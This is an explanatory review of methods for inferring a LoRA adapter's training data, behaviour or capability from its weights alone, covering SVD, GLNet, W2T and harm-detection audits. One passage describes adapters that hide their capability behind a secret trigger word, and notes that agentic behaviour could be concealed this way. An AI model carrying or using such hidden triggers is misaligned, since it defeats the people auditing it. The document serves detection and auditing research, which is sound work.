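# Inferring what capability an adapter confers from its weights alone

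## What is an adapter, and what would count as reading its capability from its weights?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method for customising a large neural network without changing its original weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft developed it for language models in *LoRA* (2021), and users of image generators have since adopted it. The original network is called the base model, and the small set of extra weights that a user trains on top of it is called the adapter. One base model can work with any number of adapters, swapped in and out as the task changes. An adapter might give an image generator a drawing style or a recurring character, or teach a language model to handle one kind of request. People publish adapters on hubs, which are websites such as Hugging Face and Civitai where anyone can upload and download models.

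Someone who opens a downloaded adapter sees only numbers. The usual way to find out what it does is to attach it to its base model and try it. Researchers in weight space learning, a field that treats trained models as data to learn from, are trying to build software that infers an adapter's properties directly from those numbers.

### How the matrices work

A neural network consists largely of weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by its matrix W and passes the result on. Hu and colleagues keep W frozen and add a second term:

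h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only A and B. It starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model. The product BA has the same shape as W. It is called the update matrix, written ΔW, and is the entire change the adapter makes to that layer, apart from a constant scaling factor that matters little here.

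The number r is the rank, which the trainer picks in advance. A reduces the k numbers of the input to r numbers, and B expands those r numbers back to d. The adapter's update at that layer can therefore respond to at most r independent patterns in the input and add at most r independent directions to the output. (The natural choice of these patterns and directions is called the singular directions of ΔW.) Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is simple enough to fit within a low rank. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough, where the full matrix allowed a rank of 12,288.

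A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in language models, has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 entries each, or 131,072 in all, which is about 0.8% of the full matrix. An adapter has a pair like this for each of the many matrices it changes. The rank-8 adapters in *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) change 252 matrices of Qwen3-8B, a language model with roughly eight billion weights, and each adapter contains 21.8 million numbers.

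An operator can also add BA into W permanently, which leaves one full-size model and no separate adapter. Anyone who has both the original and merged models can recover ΔW by subtracting the original weights from the merged ones.

### What the file contains and what it leaves out

Hugging Face maintains a widely used library for training and loading adapters, and its *PEFT checkpoint format* describes the three files the library saves. The first contains the matrices A and B for each adapted layer, under names that identify the layer. The second is a short configuration file, which normally records the rank, the scaling constant, the parts of the network that the adapter changes and the name of the base model. The third is a README, the "model card", which the library creates with a few entries filled in and leaves for the uploader to complete.

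Very little of this is required. The loader does not need the README, and the configuration file can contain only the type of adapter and the list of layers it applies to. Including the name of the base model is recommended but optional. The format does not require the training data, the prompts the maker had in mind or any test results. Uploaders choose what description to write, if any, and Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, found detailed training records for fewer than a quarter of 63,288 image adapters on one large platform.

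Adapter files are small because they leave out the base model. Hu and colleagues cut a customised copy of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by adapting two matrices per layer at rank 4. By their arithmetic, a hundred customised versions then take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for full copies. For a much smaller language model, Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* gives an adapter size of 6.3 megabytes. Users still have to get the base model separately, but for popular open models that is a single download.

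### What counts as reading the weights

A weight-only reading is any inference from the adapter file made without running the model. Researchers use phrases like "from weights alone" more loosely. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) ask whether an auditor can detect a harmful image adapter from its weights alone, without generating a picture. Their method attaches the adapter to the base model, feeds in random noise and records the activity of an internal layer, so it still runs the model and measures its response. Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, do a weight-only reading in the strict sense, because they compute everything from A and B by linear algebra without loading the base model.

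"Reading an adapter's capability" may mean any of three things, which differ in what the reader learns. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is about what data the maker used to train the adapter. Africa and colleagues made several hundred image adapters, each from pictures of a single subject, and trained simple classifiers to recover the subject from the weights. On adapters made from synthetic faces, the classifiers could tell child, youth and adult apart almost perfectly. These labels describe the age group in the training pictures, so the result would hold even if some of the adapters drew faces badly.

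A claim about behaviour concerns what the model does with the adapter attached, such as how often it answers correctly or whether it has a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to predict, from an adapter's weights, the accuracy a small Llama language model would reach with it on a set of school science questions. The predictions were off by about 0.3 percentage points on average. All the adapters had the same base model and training task but differed in their training settings, so the network had to learn which of them had trained well. This is useful, but it is far from working out what an unfamiliar adapter is for by inspecting it.

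An adapter confers a capability if it lets the model do something the base model could not. Judging this requires knowing how well the base model does by itself, which no adapter file contains. An adapter that brings a model to 80% on a test has conferred a lot if the base model scores 20%, and almost nothing if it scores 79%.

### Why capability is the hardest to read

An adapter's effect depends on its base model, which makes its capability hard to read from its weights alone. In the equation above, the adapter adds BAx at a layer, where x comes from the frozen layers below, and the frozen layers above determine the effect of the sum. The same ΔW could therefore have a large effect in one base model and do nothing useful in another. Swadha and colleagues point out that an adapter made for a Qwen model will not even load on a Llama model. Other adapters matter too, since users can stack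 several on one base model, and a harmful capability may appear only when they are combined.

Capability also depends on the surrounding software. A language model only produces text, so when it writes a request to search the web or delete a file, another program has to carry out the request and return the result.

Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that capability "is not an intrinsic property of a LoRA in isolation", partly because whether a platform treats an adapter as harmful depends on the expected use and on what the platform tolerates. They therefore turn to training data, and define an adapter as harmful if its maker directly trained it on material from a harmful category. Han and colleagues subtitled their paper "LoRA Weights Already Know What They Can Do", but their evidence better supports their advice to treat tools for reading weights as analytical aids and not as definitive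 judgments of a model's capability, intent or safety.

A weight-only reading of capability still makes sense if an auditor fixes the base model, the surrounding software and the test, because the gain in test score then depends only on the adapter. The auditor can run a few thousand adapters, record the gain from each, and train a meta-classifier (a classifier whose inputs are trained models or adapters) to predict the gain for new ones. Han and colleagues did this with test accuracy. The measured gains serve as training labels and carry the information about the base model, so the prediction holds only for the base model, software and test used to produce them.

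### Adapters that turn a model into an agent

An agency-conferring adapter is one that makes its base model markedly better at pursuing multi-step tasks through actions such as tool calls. The base model alone answers one request at a time, but with the adapter it can take an action, use the result to choose the next one, and continue until the task is done.

Swadha and colleagues trained an adapter to play ALFWorld, a text-based household game in which the player issues a series of commands to complete tasks such as finding a mug, heating it and putting it on a shelf. Without an adapter, the language model Qwen2.5-7B won about 25% of 134 test games. With a rank-16 adapter trained on 1,477 games of expert play, it won 81.3%.

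The example also shows that one of the three claims can be true without the others. "Expert play of household games" would correctly describe the training data, but the adapted model was not good at all such games. It won every game that involved cleaning, heating, cooling or just moving one object, and lost all 17 games that required two objects. The base model wins about a quarter of those, so the adapter made it worse at that kind of game. Whether the model was unable to play before is also debatable. When the researchers put three expert games into the unadapted model's prompt, it won 68 to 71% of the test games. The adapter therefore raises the win rate by about 56 points over the bare base model, but by only 10 to 13 over the well-prompted one. Any definition that uses the word "markedly" has to name the baseline, because that choice can decide whether an adapter counts.

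One reason to look for such adapters without running them is the number of adapters being made. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite a report from Civitai that users trained hundreds of thousands of new adapters there in a single month. Those are mostly image adapters, but language adapters may become numerous too. Developers already write "skills", short documents that teach a language model how to do a type of job, and Swadha and colleagues describe a growing practice of compiling these into adapters to keep prompts short. A user can read a skill document before trusting it, but loses that chance once the skill exists only as an adapter's weights.

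The second problem is the amount of computation that testing takes, which is a bigger problem for agents than for most models. Testing a chatbot can take one reply per question. Swadha and colleagues allowed about 50 moves per game, so running one adapter once through their narrow benchmark of 134 games can take about 6,700 model calls. Testing a hundred thousand adapters this way would take up to 670 million calls. The results also depend on the prompts, as Han and colleagues note, so a weak result may only mean that the prompts were poor.

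An adapter's capability can also be hidden behind a trigger. Africa and colleagues built 60 image adapters that produced their real subject only when the prompt contained a rare made-up word, so a tester who does not know the word sees ordinary pictures. There is no obvious reason an uploader could not hide agentic behaviour in the same way, but the file contains all the weights whether or not anyone guesses the trigger.

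The last reason is legal and applies mainly to image models. Suriyakumar and colleagues explain that attempting to generate child sexual abuse material is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the tester's purpose. In Britain, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) creates an offence covering AI models that someone has optimised to produce such material. A UK government announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, describes powers for ministers to designate authorised testers, but a hub might not be designated. The pressure for weight-only methods has been strongest here, which explains why some of the most careful work concerns image models. Testing whether an adapter can play a household game is legal, so for agency-conferring adapters the argument rests on volume, cost and triggers.

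### How researchers score a classifier

Most of these classifiers score each adapter, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. Suppose one gives three agency-conferring adapters scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. Three positives and four harmless adapters make 12 pairs. The positive at 0.9 scores above all four harmless adapters, and those at 0.7 and 0.4 each score above three, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1.0, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

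The hub has to choose a threshold to act on the scores. If it flags everything above 0.5, it catches two of the three agency-conferring adapters and wrongly flags one of the four harmless ones. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless adapters that the classifier flags, here 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 reduces that rate to zero, but the hub then catches only one of the three agency-conferring adapters. The AUROC is 0.83 in both cases, so a high AUROC is not enough to show that a classifier is fit for use. On a hub with 100,000 harmless adapters, even a 1% false-positive rate means wrongly flagging 1,000 of them.

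Some papers also misstate the chance level. When a classifier sorts adapters into several categories, researchers often compute an AUROC for each category against the rest and take the average. Chance for that average is still 0.5. For adapters with a hidden trigger, Africa and colleagues compare an average of 0.83 over three age groups with a "chance floor" of 0.33, which is the accuracy of guessing among three options. The proper comparison is 0.5, which they also got when they shuffled the labels in another experiment. The 0.83 is therefore a real signal, but a smaller one than their wording suggests.

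## Why do an adapter's weights record what it was trained on?

Each training example changes an adapter's weights slightly, and changes in the same direction add up. If most of the examples have something in common, the finished weights reflect it. Africa and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the update matrix has one input direction and one output direction.

### An update with a single direction

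In this model the update to a layer is

ΔW = γwaᵀ

where a is a list of numbers as long as the layer's input, w is a list as long as its output, and γ sets the strength. The entry of waᵀ in row i and column j is the i-th number of w times the j-th number of a. When an input x arrives, the update adds

ΔWx = γ(aᵀx)w

to the layer's output. The term aᵀx is a single number, found by multiplying the matching entries of a and x and adding up the results. It is large when x points the same way as a, and zero when the two are perpendicular. So a determines when the update fires, and w is what it adds. In an adapter trained on pictures of one dog, a would respond to signs that the prompt calls for that dog, and w would push the picture towards looking like it.

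Suppose γ = 5, a = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (0.8, 0.6). The update matrix then has the rows (2.4, 3.2) and (1.8, 2.4). Here is its effect on three inputs of equal length:

| Input x | aᵀx | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (20, 15) |
| (5, 0) | 3 | (12, 9) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The update always adds a multiple of w, though the amount varies. Someone who has only the matrix can recover w and a up to scale without trying any inputs, because its columns, (2.4, 1.8) and (3.2, 2.4), are both multiples of w and its rows are both multiples of a.

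### Singular value decomposition

Most adapters have a rank above one, so their updates mix several directions. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard calculation that separates them. It rewrites any update matrix of rank r as a sum of single-direction updates:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each input singular direction v takes the place of a, and each output singular direction u takes the place of w. The singular value σ is the strength of its term, and the terms run from strongest to weakest. The u's are unit vectors perpendicular to each other, and so are the v's. If the singular values all differ, the decomposition is unique, except that the u and v in a pair can both change sign.

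Suppose a second, weaker update has strength 1, input direction (0.8, −0.6) and output direction (−0.6, 0.8). Adding it to the example changes the rows to (1.92, 3.56) and (2.44, 1.92), so the columns are no longer multiples of each other. SVD still recovers the strengths 5 and 1 and all four directions.

The stable rank measures how concentrated an update is. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. Here it is 26/25 = 1.04, so almost all of the update's strength is in one direction. An update with two equally strong directions would have a stable rank of 2.

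### Why narrow training concentrates the update

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to the weights. For a single training example, the correction to a layer's matrix is −ηgxᵀ, where x is the layer's input, g lists how fast the model's error grows as each of the layer's outputs increases, and η is the step size. Each correction is therefore a single-direction update, with g as its output direction.

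Now suppose that every training example calls for roughly the same change in the output. Africa and colleagues write the g of example t as λₜw + ξₜ, a shared direction w plus a leftover ξₜ that differs between examples. The corrections then add up to

ΔW = −ηwaᵀ + E

where a is the sum of the inputs, each weighted by its λₜ, and E collects the leftovers. The first term is the single-direction update again. If the inputs also have something in common, that term grows in step with the number of examples. Random leftovers partly cancel, so over 100 examples the shared term grows a hundredfold and the leftovers only about tenfold. Africa and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. If the strongest direction in E is a tenth as strong as the shared term, the leading output direction of ΔW lies within about 6 degrees of w.

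The output direction w should survive better than the input direction a. Since B starts at zero, the first training step changes only B. Africa and colleagues show that this step preserves w but distorts a, because the correction passes through the random A. Consistent with this, when they use leading singular directions to detect what an adapter was trained on, the output directions identify the subject with an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.82 for the input directions.

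This derivation explains the pattern but doesn't prove that real adapters must follow it. It assumes plain gradient descent on the full matrix, whereas Africa and colleagues trained their adapters with Adam and AdamW, which rescale the step for each weight separately. B and A also affect each other's corrections once training is under way.

Training on a broad mix of tasks should spread the update across more directions. If the examples come from ten unrelated tasks that need ten different output directions, each direction gets about a tenth of the corrections, the stable rank moves towards ten, and no single direction describes the adapter.

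The strongest direction in an adapter's weights may also have little to do with what its maker wanted. It reflects whatever the training examples share, which could be a photographic style or a fixed reply format. An adapter trained on logs of an agent's work might record the format of the tool calls more strongly than any ability to plan. Adapters for quite different skills can share one large component.

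### Early work on whole networks

Researchers predicted properties of complete networks from their weights before they tried this with adapters. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained 120,000 tiny image classifiers, each with 4,970 weights, on four standard image datasets. They trained a second model to predict each classifier's accuracy from its weights. The best predictions came from 56 summary statistics per network, such as the mean, variance and quartiles of each layer's weights. On one dataset, these explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy, slightly more than the full list of weights did. However, many of the networks did no better than guessing, so some of this success probably came from separating failed training runs from successful ones.

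Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, studied what a network's weights reveal about how it was made. They trained 16,000 image classifiers with randomly chosen settings and saved each at 20 points during training, giving 320,000 snapshots. Their meta-classifiers predicted the training dataset, activation function, starting values and optimiser (the rule that sets the size of each correction) fairly accurately, but not the batch size. Even 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network, held a good deal of this information.

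The most useful clues to the training images were in the first layer, whose filters pick out simple features such as edges and so depend directly on the kind of picture. But the starting values and the optimiser were generally easier to identify than the training images. A meta-classifier can therefore do well by detecting the training recipe, if the recipe is correlated with the label it is supposed to predict.

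Public collections of trained networks, known as model zoos, followed. *Model Zoos* (Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues, 2022) released 50,360 networks with more than 3.8 million saved states, so that researchers could test methods without first training thousands of networks. The field later grew large enough for *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) to divide it into understanding, representing and generating weights.

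### The first adapter studies

This work takes less compute with adapters, because each is small and all adapters for one base model start from the same frozen weights. In *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024) trained adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the paintings of 140 artists and on photographs of 25 architectural styles. They made 30 adapters per style, each from a different set of 15 images.

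Each adapter was a list of about six million numbers. Liu and colleagues shortened the lists with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a collection varies most and describes each item by its position along them. They then used an algorithm to sort the adapters into groups without any labels, and scored the groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0% for random grouping and 100% for a perfect match with the true styles. For adapters left out of the PCA, grouping by weights scored 96.5% for artists and 99.3% for architecture. Grouping with the best image-recognition models scored about 89% on both, even though those models had the original training pictures.

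Liu and colleagues also used the weights to search a collection for adapters of the same style as a new one, which had been trained on images that no adapter in the collection had used. Comparing weights worked about as well as comparing the original training images. In nearly every test, it worked much better than comparing images generated with the adapters, and generating those images for the artists took about 210 hours on a graphics processor.

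All these adapters had the same base model, rank and training settings. Even training on three images instead of 15 moved adapters away from the others of their style, so Liu and colleagues had to train extra ones to correct for it. When Africa and colleagues applied the method to rank-16 adapters with varied learning rates and optimisers, it sorted them into seven subjects with an AUROC of only 0.673.

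In *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, Duszenko and Bielak (2025) worked on a larger scale, training 100,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion. All were rank-one, the simplest possible kind, so every update has exactly the form γwaᵀ. Each adapter learned from 4 to 15 pictures of one specific thing, such as a breed of dog. The classifier predicted which of ten general categories the pictures came from, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

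| What the classifier received | 1,000 adapters | 10,000 adapters | 50,000 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99,648 weights | 15.6% | 65.8% | 93.3% |
| Weights shortened by PCA | 42.2% | 81.4% | 78.3% |
| 5–7 statistics for the whole adapter | 16.2% | 64.8% | 93.2% |
| Statistics for each A and B separately | 33.2% | 44.2% | 63.7% |

With 1,000 adapters, the classifier had far too few examples to learn from nearly 100,000 weights, so giving it fewer inputs helped. With 50,000 adapters, using all the weights worked best. The third row is hard to explain. Five numbers summarizing a whole adapter did almost as well as all its weights and much better than separate statistics for each matrix, which contain nearly all the same information and more. Until someone reproduces that result, it is weak evidence that a few summary numbers are enough.

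Duszenko and Bielak also trained a classifier on one layer at a time, using only 1,000 adapters. The best accuracy, 97%, came from a cross-attention layer, which feeds information from the text prompt into the image. Most self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to each other, did little better than guessing. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, had found cross-attention to be the least useful part of the network for recognising style.

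The captions may explain the difference. Duszenko and Bielak trained every adapter with the prompt "a photo of sks" followed by the name of the general category, which the classifier had to predict. Some of the signal could therefore come from the word "dog" in the prompt rather than from the training images of dogs. Liu and colleagues avoided style words and gave each adapter its own random identifier. Captions can't be the full explanation, however, because Africa and colleagues could still identify the subject from cross-attention layers after training with randomised captions.

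In a smaller test, Duszenko and Bielak identified adapters trained on sexually explicit images with 98% accuracy. They used only 160 adapters, 32 of them for testing, and chose the layer that did best in the evaluation. The explicit images were anime and manga drawings, while the harmless ones came from ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, so the classifier may have learned to tell drawings from photographs.

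### When the traces fade

All these adapters had narrow training sets. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of narrow training by comparing 33 fine-tuned models with the originals. Their method requires running the models, not just reading their weights. They ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text, recorded the activations, meaning the numbers passing through a middle layer, over the first five tokens (words or parts of words), and averaged the difference between the two versions.

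The averages contained clear traces of the training data. One model had learned to love cats from training only on number sequences. When Minder and colleagues converted its average difference into words, "cat" and "kitty" were among the top results. When they added the difference back while the model wrote a joke about a barista and a physicist, the output included a "cozy cat coffee".

They then gave the traces to a language model acting as an investigator and asked it to work out what each model had learned. With the traces and five questions to each model, it identified the broad purpose of 91% of the models. Without the traces, it identified it for only 39%, even with 50 questions. Another language model graded the answers and passed any that got the general topic right. The investigator got most of the details right for only 30% of the models with the traces, and for 1% without them.

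Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. When every training example involves the same concept, a model can reduce its error by always pushing towards that concept. In the single-direction update, training does not make a selective, because it never includes an input on which the update should stay off. They tested the idea by removing the trace while the models ran. The models got worse on their training data, as expected. Two of the three also got better on ordinary web text, while the result for the third was unclear.

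If this explanation is right, adding unrelated data should make the traces fade, and it did. Minder and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents containing false facts, mixed with ordinary web text. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average grade fell below the level for identifying the topic. The models also believed the false facts less firmly, though the drop was small for two of the three. The broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

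A trace of the training data can fade from the activations but remain in the weights. Running web text through the model reveals only the part of an update that web text activates. If mixed training makes *a* more selective, the average activation difference shrinks, but *w* can still be in the matrix for a weight-only method to find. Image adapters provide some evidence for this. Africa and colleagues mixed pictures of faces into otherwise unrelated training sets and could still detect the faces from the weights when they made up 5 to 10% of the set, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88.

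## How does a neural network take an adapter as its input?

A neural network can take an adapter as one long list of every number in its B and A matrices. Training a network on labelled lists like this works badly for most adapters, because many different lists describe the same adapter.

### Many files for one update

A model with an adapter attached uses only the product BA, and different pairs of matrices can have the same product. For example, a rank-one adapter for a layer with two inputs and two outputs might have the column (1, 2) as B and the row (3, 4) as A. Its update matrix BA has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Doubling B to (2, 4) and halving A to (1.5, 2) changes every number in the file, but the update matrix stays the same, so the model behaves the same. SVD of the update matrix therefore gives the same result for both files: a singular value of about 11.18, the output direction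 (0.45, 0.89) and the input direction (0.6, 0.8).

This holds at any rank. If G is an invertible r × r matrix, meaning that another matrix G⁻¹ exactly undoes its effect, then

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

In the example, G is the number 2. Mathematicians call the set of all invertible r × r matrices GL(r), so researchers call this freedom the GL(r) symmetry. At rank 8, G has 64 entries, and each adapted matrix can have a different G.

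Above rank one, G can also mix the columns of B with each other. The update with strengths 5 and 1 from the previous section has, among many others, these two files:

| | Columns of B | Rows of A |
|---|---|---|
| First file | (4, 3) and (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) |
| Second file | (4, 3) and (3.4, 3.8) | (−0.2, 1.4) and (0.8, −0.6) |

In both files, B times A gives the rows (1.92, 3.56) and (2.44, 1.92). Suppose an analyst deletes the second column of B and the second row of A to find out what that column does. In the first file, this leaves the component of strength 5 unchanged. In the second, it leaves the rows (−0.8, 5.6) and (−0.6, 4.2), a different update of strength about 7. A single column of B therefore has no meaning on its own.

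According to *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026), the pair of matrices A and B that training produces depends on accidents such as the starting values, the order of the examples and the random seed. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) reports that rescaling the columns of B in six trained language adapters, and the rows of A to match, changed none of the models' predictions and shifted their raw output scores by at most 0.00002.

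With rank-one adapters the problem nearly disappears, since G is a single number. This may be why Duszenko and Bielak's classifier worked so well on the raw weights of their rank-one adapters. Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues also used raw weights in *Adapters as Data* (2026). Each of their rank-one adapters was trained on one synthetic face and had 99,648 numbers, which they cut into 312 pieces. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on about 5,700 adapters. The reconstructed adapters still produced recognisable faces. Moving an adapter's weights along a direction fitted to the raw weights could make its face gradually go bald. When they trained one autoencoder on both rank-one and rank-two adapters, its rank-one reconstructions were about 32% worse, which they attribute to one model having to handle both ranks. Their scores for detecting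 facial attributes are somewhat optimistic, because adapters of the same face could end up in both the training and test data.

The rows of B and the columns of A need no such treatment, because all adapters for one base model attach to the same frozen weights. The 17th output of a given layer therefore means the same thing in every adapter. Networks trained from scratch lack this common reference, because their hidden units can be reordered without changing what the network computes. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) designs a network that accounts for this reordering, so that it can take complete networks of many shapes as input. Relying on the common reference also limits a meta-classifier to one base model, since the 17th output of a layer in a Qwen model has no counterpart in a Llama model.

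### GLNet: a network that ignores G

One remedy is to design the network so that G cannot affect its output. *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024) did this with GLNet and compared it with four simpler designs.

GLNet begins by multiplying B on the left by a learned matrix Φ, and A on the right by a learned matrix Ψᵀ. It then multiplies the two results together. If someone has rewritten the adapter with G, the product is

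(ΦBG)(G⁻¹AΨᵀ) = ΦBAΨᵀ

and G cancels. To see this with the rank-one example, let Φ and Ψ simply add up the entries. The first file gives 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 4 = 7, with the product 21. The second gives 6 and 3.5, and the product is again 21.

Φ and Ψ also reduce thousands of rows and columns to about 32 each, so each adapted matrix becomes a 32 × 32 table of 1,024 numbers whatever the adapter's rank. An ordinary neural network makes the prediction from these tables. Putterman and colleagues prove that any linear layer that treats G consistently must have the same form as Φ and Ψ. They also designed a matching nonlinear layer, but often left it out because one linear layer was enough. In those cases GLNet is a learned summary of ΔW followed by a standard classifier.

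The four simpler designs all end in an ordinary network and differ in what it receives:

- **Raw weights:** the numbers in B and A, as one list.
- **Aligned weights:** B and A after a rotation that brings them as close as possible to one template adapter. This removes differences due to rotation, but not those due to stretching.
- **Singular values:** the strengths of each update, without the directions.
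- **Full update:** every entry of BA. G has no effect here either, but a first layer of just 64 units would need over a billion weights to take in one 4096 by 4096 matrix. On the largest models that Putterman and colleagues simulated, this design ran out of memory.

They made three collections of adapters to test the designs. The first had 3,900 image adapters, each trained on 21 photos of one celebrity, and the task was to predict five attributes of the celebrity. The second had 2,046 image adapters, each trained on some of ten object classes, and the tasks were to identify the classes and how many there were. The third had 2,000 adapters for a small Qwen language model, each trained on science questions from a random subset of 19 sources. The tasks were to identify those sources and to predict the adapter's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions.

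| Network receives | Celebrity attributes | Which classes | How many classes | Which sources | ARC-Challenge accuracy (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 72.4% | 49.6% | 20.9% | 51.6% | 0.107 |
| Aligned weights | 87.2% | 87.8% | 35.2% | 55.0% | 0.965 |
| Singular values | 77.3% | 65.6% | 73.1% | 55.1% | 0.983 |
| Full update | 89.1% | 88.9% | 31.6% | 62.5% | 0.981 |
| GLNet | 91.3% | 90.4% | 46.8% | 60.5% | 0.987 |

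R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the predictions explain, so 1 is perfect. The raw-weight network learned almost nothing. It scored 72.4% on celebrity attributes in every run, which is probably what a network would score by always giving the more common answer. Aligning the weights recovered most of the lost performance on celebrity attributes and on which classes an adapter had seen, but not on how many classes it had seen.

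The network predicted how many image classes an adapter was trained on much better than which ones when its input was the adapter's singular values. This makes sense because singular values measure only the strength of an update. Changing the sign of every entry in B reverses the update, which can ruin the model, but leaves the singular values the same. Yet singular values alone predicted accuracy on ARC-Challenge almost as well as GLNet did. Putterman and colleagues had chosen the training settings at random, so the network could do well by estimating how strongly each adapter had been trained, without detecting what it had learned.

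The results for language adapters also show that training data can be harder to infer from the weights than behaviour. Several designs explained 98% of the variation in test accuracy, but none identified the training sources with more than 62.5% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Once trained, such a network takes little compute to use. In the published version of *GL Equivariant Metanetworks for Learning on Low Rank Weight Spaces*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2025) report that they trained over ten thousand adapters and estimated test accuracy more than 50,000 times faster than standard evaluation. But someone still has to train and test the thousands of adapters from which the network learns.

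### W2T: removing G first

The W2T system of Han and colleagues converts each adapter to a standard form, the SVD of its update matrix, before passing it to the network. The SVD depends only on the product BA. Any network can then take this form as input without special layers.

Calculating the SVD directly would mean building the full update matrix. W2T avoids this with a QR decomposition, a standard calculation that splits a tall matrix into a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and a small square matrix R. The steps for each adapted matrix are:

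1. Split B into Q_B and R_B, and Aᵀ into Q_A and R_A. Both R matrices are only r × r.
2. Multiply the small matrices to get M = R_B R_Aᵀ, which is also r × r.
3. Calculate the SVD of M. Its singular values are exactly those of ΔW.
4. Multiply the output directions of M by Q_B, and its input directions by Q_A, to get the singular directions of ΔW.

In the first file of the rank-one example, R_B is the length of (1, 2), about 2.236, and R_A is the length of (3, 4), which is 5. In the second file, R_B is about 4.472 and R_A is 2.5. Both files give the same Q matrices and the same M, about 11.18.

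For a d by k matrix and an adapter of rank r, the short route takes on the order of (d + k)r² + r³ operations, compared with dkr for multiplying out BA. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8, that is about 525,000 against 134 million. In Han and colleagues' timings, the short route took a median of 0.78 milliseconds per matrix and the direct SVD took 73 milliseconds, and the results differed negligibly.

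Two ambiguities remain. The first is the sign of each u and v pair, which W2T settles with a fixed rule. The second arises when two singular values are equal, because their directions can then be rotated together without changing the update. Exact ties are rare, but when two values are close, a tiny change in the update can rotate their directions far. Near-ties are most likely in adapters trained on a broad mix of tasks, whose strength is spread over many directions.

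W2T then turns each singular component into a token, a fixed-length list of numbers that a transformer can process. (A transformer is a network that updates each token using information from the others.) It shortens u and v with two separate learned projections, because u describes the layer's output and v its input, and merges the results. It then takes the logarithm of the singular value, to compress very large values, and uses the result to rescale and shift the token. An adapter that changes 50 matrices at rank 8 becomes 400 tokens.

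The tokens then pass through two transformers. The first processes the r tokens of each matrix together and then averages them into one, giving more weight to components with larger singular values. W2T adds learned labels for the layer's depth and the type of matrix, and the second transformer relates the matrices to each other. A final weighted average produces one list of numbers for the whole adapter, called its embedding, which a small classifier uses to make the prediction.

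Han and colleagues tested whether their method's advantage comes from the standard form. When they removed it and gave the transformers raw B and A, scores on celebrity attributes fell close to those of ordinary networks given raw weights. Removing either transformer lowered scores much less. When they rewrote adapters with random choices of G, the predictions barely changed with the standard form but became unreliable without it.

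### What W2T could and could not predict

Han and colleagues compared W2T with GLNet and with three general-purpose networks that received raw weights. They used 80% of each collection for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, and averaged over five runs. All the adapters were rank 8. The table shows the best of the raw-weight methods for each test:

| Test | Raw weights | GLNet | W2T |
|---|---|---|---|
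| Celebrity attributes (AUROC) | 0.607 | 0.895 | 0.896 |
| Bird attributes (AUROC) | 0.504 | 0.698 | 0.737 |
| Emotions in text (AUROC) | 0.518 | 0.478 | 0.613 |
| Accuracy on ARC-Easy (average error, points) | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Finding ARC-Challenge adapters (NDCG@10) | 39.9 | 77.8 | 99.1 |
| Finding BoolQ adapters (NDCG@10) | 45.2 | 0.0 | 50.8 |
| Finding GSM8K adapters (NDCG@10) | 33.4 | 16.7 | 25.0 |
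| Finding MBPP adapters (NDCG@10) | 75.7 | 81.4 | 88.0 |

The first three tests are about training data. In the celebrity test, Han and colleagues trained 10,177 image adapters, each on 21 photos of one person, and predicted 40 attributes such as grey hair or glasses. W2T and GLNet performed about equally well. W2T did better at predicting 312 attributes from 11,788 adapters, each trained on one bird photo.

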